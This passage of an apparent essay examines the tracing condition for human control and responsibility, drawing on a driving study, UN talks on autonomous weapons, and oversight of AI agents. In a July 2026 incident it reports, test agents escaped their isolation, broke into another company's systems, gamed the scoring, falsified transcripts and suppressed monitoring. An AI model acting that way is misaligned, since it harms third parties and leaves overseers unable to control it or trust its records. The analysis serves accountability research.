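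The drivers' ratings were much less closely related to their behaviour. The researchers predicted 15 relationships between the two and confirmed only one: the more the driver and the computer steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). The car could not understand anyone's intentions, because it followed a pre-recorded path and could not adapt to the driver. Drivers who felt understood were responding to how smoothly the steering wheel moved.

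Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014), although the researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps people who feel in control become complacent. The researchers doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. However, their analysis had already adjusted for the kind of control, so complacency could still explain differences between drives with the same kind of control. The researchers also suggest that a driver who reacts late has to make a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control.

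The finding about reaction times could also be a coincidence. With 15 tests, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.003, and this finding does not meet that threshold, although the one about feeling understood does. The experiment gives no reason to think drivers who feel in control react faster, and some reason to suspect they react more slowly.

### Feeling responsible

Contrary to both predictions, drivers did not feel more responsible when they took over more often or departed further from the computer's path. In their written answers, some said they felt more responsible during dangerous manoeuvres such as overtaking, or because they did not trust the system, and less responsible on straight, quiet roads. One felt less responsible when the wheel seemed to force the car into a move, and another when traded control left them with nothing to do.

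In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) proposes that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If this is right, making a car safer would lead its drivers to rate their own responsibility lower, without changing what others could rightly blame them for. These ratings would then be a poor measure of moral awareness, which concerns what people know about their role.

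The question was also ambiguous. The researchers asked only whether drivers "felt responsible for the driving task", because they feared that several questions about responsibility would confuse people. A driver might agree because they had caused the car's movements, because supervising it was their job, or because they expected blame for a crash. Only the last reason is close to the moral awareness requirement.

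Interpreting the written answers also required judgement. Two researchers independently checked whether each of 57 factors appeared in the answers. Both found 38 of them and they disagreed about the other 19, so they agreed on two-thirds. How good this is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, estimates chance agreement at 72% because both researchers marked most factors as present, so their result was slightly worse than chance (−0.20). Another measure, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement at only 28% and gives a moderate result of 0.54. The researchers prefer AC1 because kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. They then settled their disagreements by discussion and agreed on 47 factors. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas about what affects drivers, but it is too unreliable for deciding whether a particular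 driver meets the tracing condition.

### Testing what a driver understands

One of the seven statements was about understanding the car's behaviour. The researchers predicted that drivers would agree with it less when they steered against the computer or changed direction often, but found no evidence of either. Even a clear relationship would have been about whether these drivers felt they understood the car, not whether they actually did.

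The experiment was not designed to reveal whether they did. The researchers varied the position of the dangerous motorcycle so that people could not learn where the car would fail. This made sense for studying reactions but left drivers with no pattern to understand. The car also failed about once every 100 seconds, whereas on real roads drivers become complacent because failures are rare.

A better test would give the car a weakness that drivers could discover, such as missing motorcycles when the sun is low. After the drivers had practiced, researchers could pause the simulator at various moments and ask them whether they would need to intervene in the next few seconds. Suppose there are 40 pauses and the car is about to fail in 8 of them. A driver who always answered no would be right 32 times, or 80% of the time, but would miss every failure. Researchers would therefore have to count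 missed failures and false alarms separately. A rater could then use these results to score the driver's understanding in row C, instead of relying on general research or the driver's own account.

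## Traceability in proposed rules on autonomous weapons

Researchers can watch a driver at the moment a car fails, but the person responsible for an autonomous weapon may have finished their part hours before it attacks. As A News points out, that person may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. Writers on the law of war disagree about whether anyone can have meaningful control so far in advance, and states faced the same question when they tried to draft rules for these weapons.

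### How close to the attack a person must be

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that nobody may let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that particular use to be morally and legally legitimate. He bases this duty on the laws of war, whose rules on sparing civilians presuppose human judgement, and on the human rights to life and due process.

Mark Roorda, a specialist in military law, thinks proper procedures before launch can be enough for human control. In NATO's targeting process, commanders set objectives, and their staff study possible targets, match weapons to them and estimate the harm to civilians. Roorda argues that if they do this well, people have made the important decisions before the weapon is launched, even if nobody intervenes afterwards.

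Suppose a commander sends a weapon to patrol a road for three hours and destroy any armoured vehicle it finds. Asaro would want a person to decide whether to attack each vehicle. Roorda would ask whether the staff had checked who uses the road, how well the weapon recognises armoured vehicles and what else might be nearby during those three hours.

The tracing condition allows control at a distance because it leads back to an earlier choice. The person who understands the weapon could be the commander who launched it or an engineer who set its limits. But, as with Saxon's list, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that procedures alone give commanders this understanding. A commander can complete every step of a targeting process and still misunderstand the weapon.

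Asaro could accept all this and still object, because he cares about more than who is responsible. A commander who launches a weapon she understands can answer for the deaths it causes without anyone having considered whether to kill those particular people. Tracing does not provide that judgement. Requiring a decision close to the attack does not guarantee it either, because the operator in the light bulb example makes such a decision with every press of the button.

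Distance causes a further problem, because what a commander knows at launch can go out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. Tanks and warships do not change in this way, so the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. It proposes this to protect civilians, but the restriction would also help with tracing, because a commander's understanding at launch would be more likely to still be correct at the time of the strike.

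Diplomats have had a similar dispute. In May 2025, the chair of a UN expert group asked states whether people always need to exercise control when a weapon selects and engages a target, or can do so beforehand (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). By September 2026 the group had agreed on elements under which people exercise control "directly or indirectly", as Italy's delegate put it at a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). These elements are closer to Roorda's view than to Asaro's.

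### The elements adopted in September 2026

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty's protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the members asked the group to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding what kind, so the result could become a treaty or a set of guidelines. The group officially adopted its elements by consensus on September 4, 2026, though the talks ran into the early hours of the next day.

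The elements begin with a definition, which the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained a few hours before adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. It covers a system that chooses its own targets from a class, such as tanks, but apparently not one that attacks a particular group of targets planners have chosen, such as a single enemy formation.

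In den Bosch summarised the rest the following week. The elements affirm that the laws of war apply to these weapons, and require control and human judgement to ensure that people comply with the law. They also include measures on reducing risks at various stages of a weapon's life, and on responsibility and accountability.

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), shows how such provisions relate to the tracing condition. The group changed much of it before September.

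| Subject | Provision in the December 2025 draft | Strength | Relation to the tracing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood" | Should | Understanding |
| Unforeseeable effects | Do not use a weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require | Prohibition | Understanding |
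| Control of effects | Ensure that "those responsible" for a weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects | Should | Understanding by the people responsible |
| Training | Give guidance, training and instructions to operators and the chain of command | Should | Understanding |
| Chain of command | Ensure individual accountability, partly by operating weapons within a responsible chain of human command | Must | Responsibility, but not awareness of it |
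| Investigation | Have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents | Must | Evidence after the event |

Apart from the prohibition, the draft had stricter rules for what happens after an attack than for what people know before it. It required states to be able to investigate a bad attack and hold individuals accountable, but only recommended training those individuals to foresee one. The two philosophers reverse this priority because they want someone to be able to prevent the harm.

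The prohibition was therefore the draft's strongest support for the understanding requirement, but the group dropped it. The Red Cross told the September meeting that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had found broad support but was missing from the final text. Existing law still forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the omission does not allow states to use weapons with uncontrollable effects. But states avoided saying explicitly that a commander must be able to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do.

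### From "understood" to "can be understood"

The group also weakened the provision on capabilities. On September 3, In den Bosch told states that he had changed it because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". States would instead ensure that a weapon's capabilities "can be understood" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). His summary of the adopted elements uses the same words about a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

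This change closely resembles the choice in the 2018 definition between a person who understands a system and one who is only in a position to do so. It has the same drawback, since a manual doesn't help if the commander hasn't read it. In den Bosch is right that a state cannot guarantee what goes on in an officer's head, but it can test her and bar her from using the weapon if she fails.

Neither wording specifies who has to understand. In the December draft, "are understood by" is followed by methods (testing and training) rather than people. An army could comply by commissioning thorough tests, even if the officer who launches the weapon never saw the results.

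### No single responsible person

The provision on control of effects came closest to the tracing condition, because it applied to the people responsible for using the weapon. But it was only a recommendation, worded with "should", and it left open whether any one of those people had to understand the effects as a whole. The other provisions allowed an army to split the two requirements between people. A technical officer could learn the weapon's limits while a commander accepted responsibility for the attack, which would repeat the failure in the example of the programmers and commanders.

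The final report makes this division harder to fix from the engineers' side because, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it removed references to design and development. In den Bosch's summary still mentions measures at various stages of a weapon's life, so engineers' work remains relevant. But a chain of command does not normally include a contractor's programmers, who may know most about how the weapon fails. During the talks, the IHL Youth Initiative, a group of young lawyers and researchers, reminded states that the label "private sector" may refer to individuals who design, program and test weapons, and that some of them could be responsible under international law.

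The moral awareness requirement has even less support in the proposed rules. The Red Cross welcomed the report's affirmation that nobody can transfer accountability for decisions about these weapons to a machine. Under this principle people remain accountable, but a commander may not know she is one of them. The training in the December draft covered instructions and a weapon's capabilities and limitations, but did not mention the trainees' own accountability.

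Some support came from a provision on the chain of command, under which a human would assess both legal obligations and ethical considerations. Someone who has to weigh the ethics of an attack is likely to realise that others may judge them for it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from September 1, urged states to keep this provision. The states adopted a text without the reference to ethics three days later.

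A short rule could meet the tracing condition. It could require states to name, for each mission, a person who has the authority to cancel it, has shown in a test that they know where the weapon is likely to fail, and has confirmed that they will answer for the weapon's effects. The test is essential because without it an army could satisfy the rule by collecting signatures.

### What the group meant by "traceable"

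Until the last days, the draft also required that autonomous weapons be traceable. According to the United Nations transcript, the UK's delegate said on September 2 that this term usually refers to the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision maker. In other words, it usually means technical traceability, not the tracing condition. The UK suggested referring only to explainability.

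Other states wanted to keep the word. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with the laws of war, and Mexico thought they provided a basis for human control and accountability. Several delegations objected that these concepts do not correspond to existing legal duties, or that their meaning is uncertain.

A delegate from Utrecht University, who also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, answered the first objection and accepted part of the second. The laws of war require attackers to take precautions and to weigh the expected harm to civilians, and they can do neither without roughly foreseeing the attack's effects. Predictability is therefore already implicit in the law, though it is not a separate rule. This strong argument applies equally to the understanding requirement, because a commander who has no idea how a weapon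 behaves in a town cannot estimate how many civilians it will kill there.

Since the labels were unclear, the delegate proposed putting their substance into the other provisions. Those provisions already covered most of it, but they covered traceability the least. The solution was to add a sentence to the paragraph on investigations, under which states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned.

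In the end, the group deleted the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil, Norway, Ireland, Mexico and Cuba regretted the loss of the traceability provisions. The draft used "traceability" to refer to records, so the deletion does not directly weaken the tracing condition. But traceability probably lost the most, because it had little support elsewhere in the draft, while the other three concepts still had some.

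Records matter especially in war because outsiders can rarely examine the weapon or question the people who launched it. A News notes that public information does not always show how involved humans were in individual attacks. In den Bosch also reduced the paragraph on investigations to its "essence" on September 3, to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. Without logs, even a state that wants to investigate may be unable to tell whether its commander misjudged the weapon or the weapon did something its tests gave no reason to expect.

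### How much "must" adds

States argued over verbs because each implies a different kind of duty. One paragraph in the earlier drafts would have barred states from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected its "shall" as treaty language. In den Bosch thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had, so he removed the paragraph and left the subject for future negotiations.

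"Must" was more acceptable to states, partly because they could read it as adding no new obligations. On the afternoon of September 4, Türkiye named six paragraphs that contained the word, including one on legal reviews, in which a state checks whether international law would forbid a new weapon. Türkiye said it understood these paragraphs to reflect only each state's existing obligations. It added that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. Delegates went on negotiating that evening, so the final wording may not match Türkiye's list exactly.

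The report as a whole is also non-binding, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* makes clear. Where it says a state "must" do something, the state is obliged to do it only if another source of law already requires it. For legal reviews, that source could be a treaty the state has joined. No existing treaty requires one person to meet both parts of the tracing condition, so on Türkiye's reading the elements could not have created that duty even if they had included it.

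### Positions on new rules

The Red Cross and the Stop Killer Robots coalition come closest to the understanding requirement. The coalition's *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' "functional understanding" of a weapon is a key component of that control. The term fits the tracing condition well, because a commander needs to know what a weapon will do and where it fails, but doesn't need to understand its code.

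In August the Red Cross urged states to keep the detailed measures on human control, realistic testing and predictability. It also sought a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine their use in realistic combat without a significant risk of violations, for example against wounded or surrendering soldiers. This ban would partly meet Asaro's concern, although people inside a tank or a warship would still die without anyone deciding about them individually. After the group adopted its report, the Red Cross regretted that the text mostly restated general principles and gave little practical guidance to the weapons' developers and users.

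Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate told the September meeting that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The delegate also said that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times, and sought flexibility on human judgement. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research.

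It is reasonable to argue for some flexibility, because one form of control will not suit every weapon. A missile defence system on a ship gives people seconds to act, while a weapon searching a desert for tanks may allow hours. But the tracing condition already allows for this, because it does not fix when or how a person exercises control. Russia's position would also let each state decide how well its commanders must understand their weapons, and a state at war has an incentive to set that standard low.

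### The 2026 Review Conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. They included 70 of the convention's 128 members, a majority, but the members decide by consensus. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 states pushed for a binding treaty at the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The members reached a compromise on November 21 after negotiating all night.

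The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, though the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and pointed to an October UN resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

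Singapore warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons refused to join. That is a serious objection to proceeding without them. Guidelines these states accept could do more good than a treaty they ignore, but only if they include measures the states would not otherwise take, such as testing whether the officer who launches a weapon knows the conditions under which it will fail.

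## AI agents that act over many steps

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by planning steps and carrying them out with tools such as email or a web browser. Someone who starts an agent may set off thousands of different actions, whereas an officer who launches an autonomous weapon has one mission to think about. Most of the agent's actions are trivial and nobody approves them one by one, so it is hard to say which decision a responsible person should have understood.

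### Many small actions

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, by Kevin Baum, Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux, examines this problem using the example of a research group head who lets an agent handle her professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules and declines meetings, and refers some requests to her. It handles dozens of items an hour.

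Checking every item would defeat the purpose of having the agent. If it handles 40 items an hour in a 40-hour week and she spends 30 seconds on each, checking takes her more than 13 hours.

She could also check every item and still miss the harm. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar name. But students tend to ask at short notice, so it declines their requests more often. Suppose in one week it declines 18 of 24 requests from students and 12 of 60 from everyone else. Each of the 30 refusals looks reasonable, yet the agent has turned away 75% of the students' requests and only 20% of the others. It may also have a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, until half a dozen people have a confidential draft. Anyone who looked at the picture could see that the snow program had mistaken a husky for a wolf, but the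 agent can cause harm without any single action being a mistake.

What an agent can do also depends on its tools and on other agents. The researcher can stop a bad message before it goes out if her agent can only draft messages, but not if it can send them. If a collaborator's agent automatically posts whatever it receives to a mailing list, a manuscript her agent forwards to it will reach far more people, even though her own agent has not changed. To understand her agent, she needs to know what it has access to and what other systems do with its output, which she would not learn by testing the agent on its own.

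### Oversight before and after the agent acts

The four researchers propose that people oversee an agent mostly before it starts and after it finishes. First, the researcher using the agent writes down its purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must refer a matter to her. After the agent acts, she inspects the record, revises her instructions and starts again. Managers delegate to human staff in much the same way, but a human assistant picks up unspoken expectations through training and conversation. An agent may not, so the researcher has to write more of them down.

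The proposal links these instructions mainly to the tracking condition, because the agent should behave differently when her reasons change. But each stage also affects whether she meets the tracing condition.

Writing the instructions mostly serves the moral awareness requirement. The researcher has to think about her roles as a supervisor, a colleague and an employee bound by confidentiality rules, which helps her see who could fairly complain about what the agent does. She also needs to understand the agent to some extent beforehand, because she won't forbid it to forward attachments if she doesn't know that it can. The four researchers suggest testing draft instructions in simulations, where she could discover this before the agent affects anyone.

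While the agent acts, she learns nothing new unless it refers something to her. Tracing at this stage therefore depends on the conditions for referral, which have to cover patterns as well as single cases. If the agent refers only the cases it is uncertain about, it will never refer a refusal it is confident in. A rule requiring it to alert her once it has declined half of the students' requests would catch the problem.

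By inspecting the week's refusals, she learns how the agent behaves in practice, which helps meet the understanding requirement. She may also learn that she cares more about mentoring than her instructions implied. Inspection also supports moral awareness if students can see how the agent treated them and demand an explanation. The revised instructions then have to take effect quickly, because a change that requires months of retraining would not help this term's students.

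The weakness of this scheme is that she gains much of her understanding after the first harm. That is tolerable for a declined meeting, which she can rearrange, but not for a disaster. The four researchers accept that people should postpone high-risk uses of agents if the technology cannot support this kind of oversight, and they suspect that it currently cannot. They cite a study of live agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete.

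They also use the stages to work out who must answer when something goes wrong. Their scheme gives the following results for the students' requests.

| What goes wrong | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions are incomplete | She never wrote that students should have priority | The researcher |
| The software cannot represent them | She gave students priority except before grant deadlines, but the software drops the exception | The provider |
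| The agent does not follow them | It has the full instruction and declines students anyway | The provider |
| Inspection fails | The pattern is in the record but she does not see it | The researcher if she was careless, or the provider if the software could not show it |

Under a view called strict answerability, a person must answer for harm within her role even if nobody was at fault. The four researchers also argue that their scheme is compatible with the AI Act's duty of human oversight.

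### Records too long to read

Even if an agent explains every action correctly, the researcher may still not understand what it did. The four researchers say that a system fails if it produces a million justifications that no human can read. The tracing condition requires a person to understand, and a log of 1,600 entries a week gives the researcher using the agent little more than a theoretical opportunity to do so.

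A summary helps only if it groups the entries in the right way. Counting refusals by type of correspondent would make the problem obvious, but counting them by topic might hide it by spreading the students across a dozen categories. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which patterns matter. The researcher could ask another AI system to look for patterns, but then she needs to know what that system tends to miss.

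Critics may object that these instructions, logs and reviews create an illusion of control, and the four researchers admit that their scheme does not prevent this. A company could write good instructions and hold an inspection every Friday without changing anything. The researchers argue that their scheme makes such a pretence easier to recognise, because instructions that give reasons differ visibly from a checklist, and looking for patterns differs from filing reports. They add that the person in charge remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork.

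That reply is honest but limited, because somebody still has to look for the pretence, and the person in charge may prefer not to. A simple test would strengthen it. The researcher could change one instruction, such as the priority given to students, and predict how next week's refusals will differ. If the refusals stay the same, her instructions do not control the agent, and if they change in a way she did not expect, she does not yet understand the agent.

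### The break-in at Hugging Face

The proposal covers one person supervising one or more agents. It leaves out groups of agents that negotiate with each other, oversight shared among several people, and cases where an institution is in charge. An incident in July 2026 involved a large group of agents, several teams of people and a company.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym tasks. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED reported that the models had been told to hack, but not to break into another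 company's servers.

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Together, they reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

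METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents had already found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

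### Who could have understood the agents together

Testing one agent at a time could not have shown what hundreds would do together. Nobody had reason to test them as a group while they seemed isolated, but OpenAI had evidence well before the attack that they were not. The events below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
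| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Those who later led the response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to agents in a hacking test and their message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| July 5 | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
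| July 19 | An alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The main break-in at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about it while it was happening.

Knowledge was split among staff, much as it was at Uber before the Tempe crash. One team had seen forbidden internet access, the June responders knew about the message board, and the July responders knew that an internal service had been taken over. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board, although other staff had identified it eight days earlier. The published accounts do not identify anyone who connected these facts before the attack, so the understanding requirement was probably not met if it requires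 actual understanding.

Someone may still have been *in a position* to understand, even without reading thousands of messages or following the agents' reasoning. It would have been enough to know that the agents could communicate, had reached the internet, and had taken over an internal service. Whoever approved the restart on July 7 could have asked the May team and the June responders what they had seen. This person had a clear moment of choice, like Dan deciding to drink, and would be the natural candidate for meeting the tracing condition.

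There is less evidence about moral awareness. Staff may have seen the earlier events as problems with OpenAI's own systems, not as something another company could blame them for. METR cannot settle this, because OpenAI limited METR's investigation to June 26 through July 13 and excluded its own response from the scope. Almost everything public about what OpenAI's staff knew therefore comes from OpenAI, which is now defending itself in court.

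### Inspecting what the agents did

Even after the event, people could not inspect the records without AI help. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. The records also included about 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and the investigators had only six days at OpenAI. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

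A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes a footnote about an agent that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent-looking description. The AI system that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second one suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Another reader worries that no individual transcript will show that agents are coordinating. As with the declined students, but on a much larger scale, each record may look harmless until somebody compares it with the others.

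The records may also be false. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, apparently to fool the scoring program. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scoring programs and monitors rely on. If so, an accurate record existed, but inspectors still had to know which record to trust.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the monitors find something worrying. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. This is the kind of referral condition the four researchers recommend, and it sensibly makes stopping the default. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic,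 since OpenAI now knows what to look for. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company reported in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which could prevent a referral from reaching staff.

### The dispute over foreseeability

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The state accuses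 the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking unfair competition law. It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices the state considers risky.

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its technical report attributes the incident to impossible tasks, persistent agents, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals, which it calls a "rare and unexpected confluence of events."

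The two sides disagree partly because they describe the event at different levels of detail, as Fischer and Tognazzini did with Jeff the Jerk. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored. One investigator titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and Hugging Face's chief executive called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks in general for nearly a decade, but no one could have known from those warnings which test to stop.

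California's case is strongest at a level between these. By July 5, OpenAI had evidence that agents in its hacking tests could escape their isolation and take over systems they were not supposed to touch. It was foreseeable that they might do so again and reach somebody else's systems, and this risk was specific enough to justify keeping the tests off. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the weaknesses it knew about and the agents then found new ones, but it was testing the agents for their ability to find new weaknesses.

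The "confluence" was also less of a coincidence than the word suggests. ExploitGym had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI deliberately let some agents work on the tasks for far longer than its products allow, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. In OpenAI's favour, it found some of the connections between these facts only in retrospect, and outsiders can easily overestimate how obvious they were at the time.

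The figure of 80 incidents is also inconclusive unless we know how serious they were, how closely they resembled the attack, and whether anyone knew about them before July. CBS News reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, but ignoring signs and missing them are different failures. Someone who understood the signs and ignored them may have met the tracing condition but used their control badly. If everyone missed the signs, the condition failed, and the question is whether somebody should have noticed.

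The sides also differ over which act needs explaining. California accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI says that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". That would matter if the charge were deliberate hacking, because the offence lies in *knowingly* hacking a website, as the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* But people chose to develop and test the models without those safeguards before any agent reached Hugging Face, and they can be responsible for that choice even though nobody told the agents to attack.

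## Whether traceability can ground control and responsibility

A junior programmer can meet the tracing condition, as written, by understanding a system and expecting blame for it, even without the power to stop its release. This suggests that tracing is not enough for control. It may also be unnecessary for responsibility, because we sometimes hold people responsible for a harm when none of them understood the system that caused it.

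Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say that tracing is sufficient for control, but companies and regulators may be tempted to treat it that way because finding one well-informed person is easier than changing how an organisation makes decisions.

### An engineer who cannot stop the release

Suppose a company makes robots that deliver parcels along pavements. An engineer discovers that the new version does not recognise white canes, so it does not give way to blind pedestrians. She wrote part of the detection software and expects people to blame her if a robot knocks someone down. She warns the sales director, who decides when to release new versions. He does not understand the technical details and releases the robot anyway. A month later, one of the robots knocks down a blind man and breaks his hip.

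The company can argue that the engineer met the tracing condition, but she had no control over the release.

A defender of the condition could reply that it covers only *legitimate* moral reactions, and that blaming a powerless engineer would not be legitimate. This would make power an unstated part of the definition. The reply also leaves out milder reactions. The injured man may legitimately ask the engineer what she knew and whom she told, and because she can foresee that he will, she still meets the moral awareness requirement.

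A later version of the condition comes closer to what is needed. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) require a person who is aware of her role and able to comply with it. They think a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road when she knows that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. In a footnote, they say this claim is more controversial for developers, who have less power over such decisions.

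If U(x) means that a person understands the system, A(x) that she is morally aware, and P(x) that she has the power to prevent the harm, the condition should be:

∃x (U(x) ∧ A(x) ∧ P(x))

The engineer has understanding and awareness, and the director has the power. The company could meet this condition by letting the engineer delay a release, or by making sure the director understands her warning and knows he will have to answer for ignoring it.

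Power comes in degrees, and control requires power that comes with the job. The engineer might have stopped the release by going to a newspaper and losing her job. We may admire people who do this, but a company cannot claim to control its robots on the grounds that an employee could have ruined her career to stop them.

### Matching responsibility to authority

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, offer a more general repair. They want people to be able to act on their responsibility instead of serving as scapegoats, and they adopt a rule from earlier work by Frank Flemisch and others:

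responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Authority is the control that a person is permitted to exercise. Ability includes skill and the information, tools and time needed to use it. A driver with full authority over a car has little ability to steer it to safety if the car warns her only at the last second. A manager may have final authority over hiring but merely approve a program's recommendations.

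Applying the rule to the delivery robots reveals a different problem for each person. Suppose the company also employs a remote operator who watches 40 robots at once and can stop any of them.

| Person | Ability | Authority | Responsibility the company assigns | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Can find and fix the fault | Cannot delay a release | The robot's safety | Responsibility exceeds authority |
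| Director | Does not understand the test results | Can delay a release | The release date | Authority exceeds ability |
| Operator | Can watch only a few robots properly | Can stop any robot | Every collision | Authority and responsibility exceed ability |

The rule protects people from unfair blame, but it sets only an upper limit on responsibility. A company could satisfy it by giving nobody any authority and holding nobody responsible. Tracing adds a lower limit by requiring at least one person who can be held responsible. The rule is still needed alongside tracing, because tracing alone would allow that person to be a scapegoat.

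The rule also has to apply at the right time. For a drunk driver, that is when he chose to drink, not when he hits someone, by which time he could do little to avoid it. Similarly, the director cannot excuse himself by saying the test results were too technical, since he could have asked the engineer to explain them.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a requirement linking people to a system's actions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility for it, and investigators should be able to identify the human decisions that led to any outcome. The researchers acknowledge that this may demand more than the 2018 definition. The new requirement would cover the director, whom the original condition ignores once the engineer has met it. It would also take a great deal of record-keeping, and the company would still have to decide which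 of its thousands of design choices are morally important.

### What tracking adds

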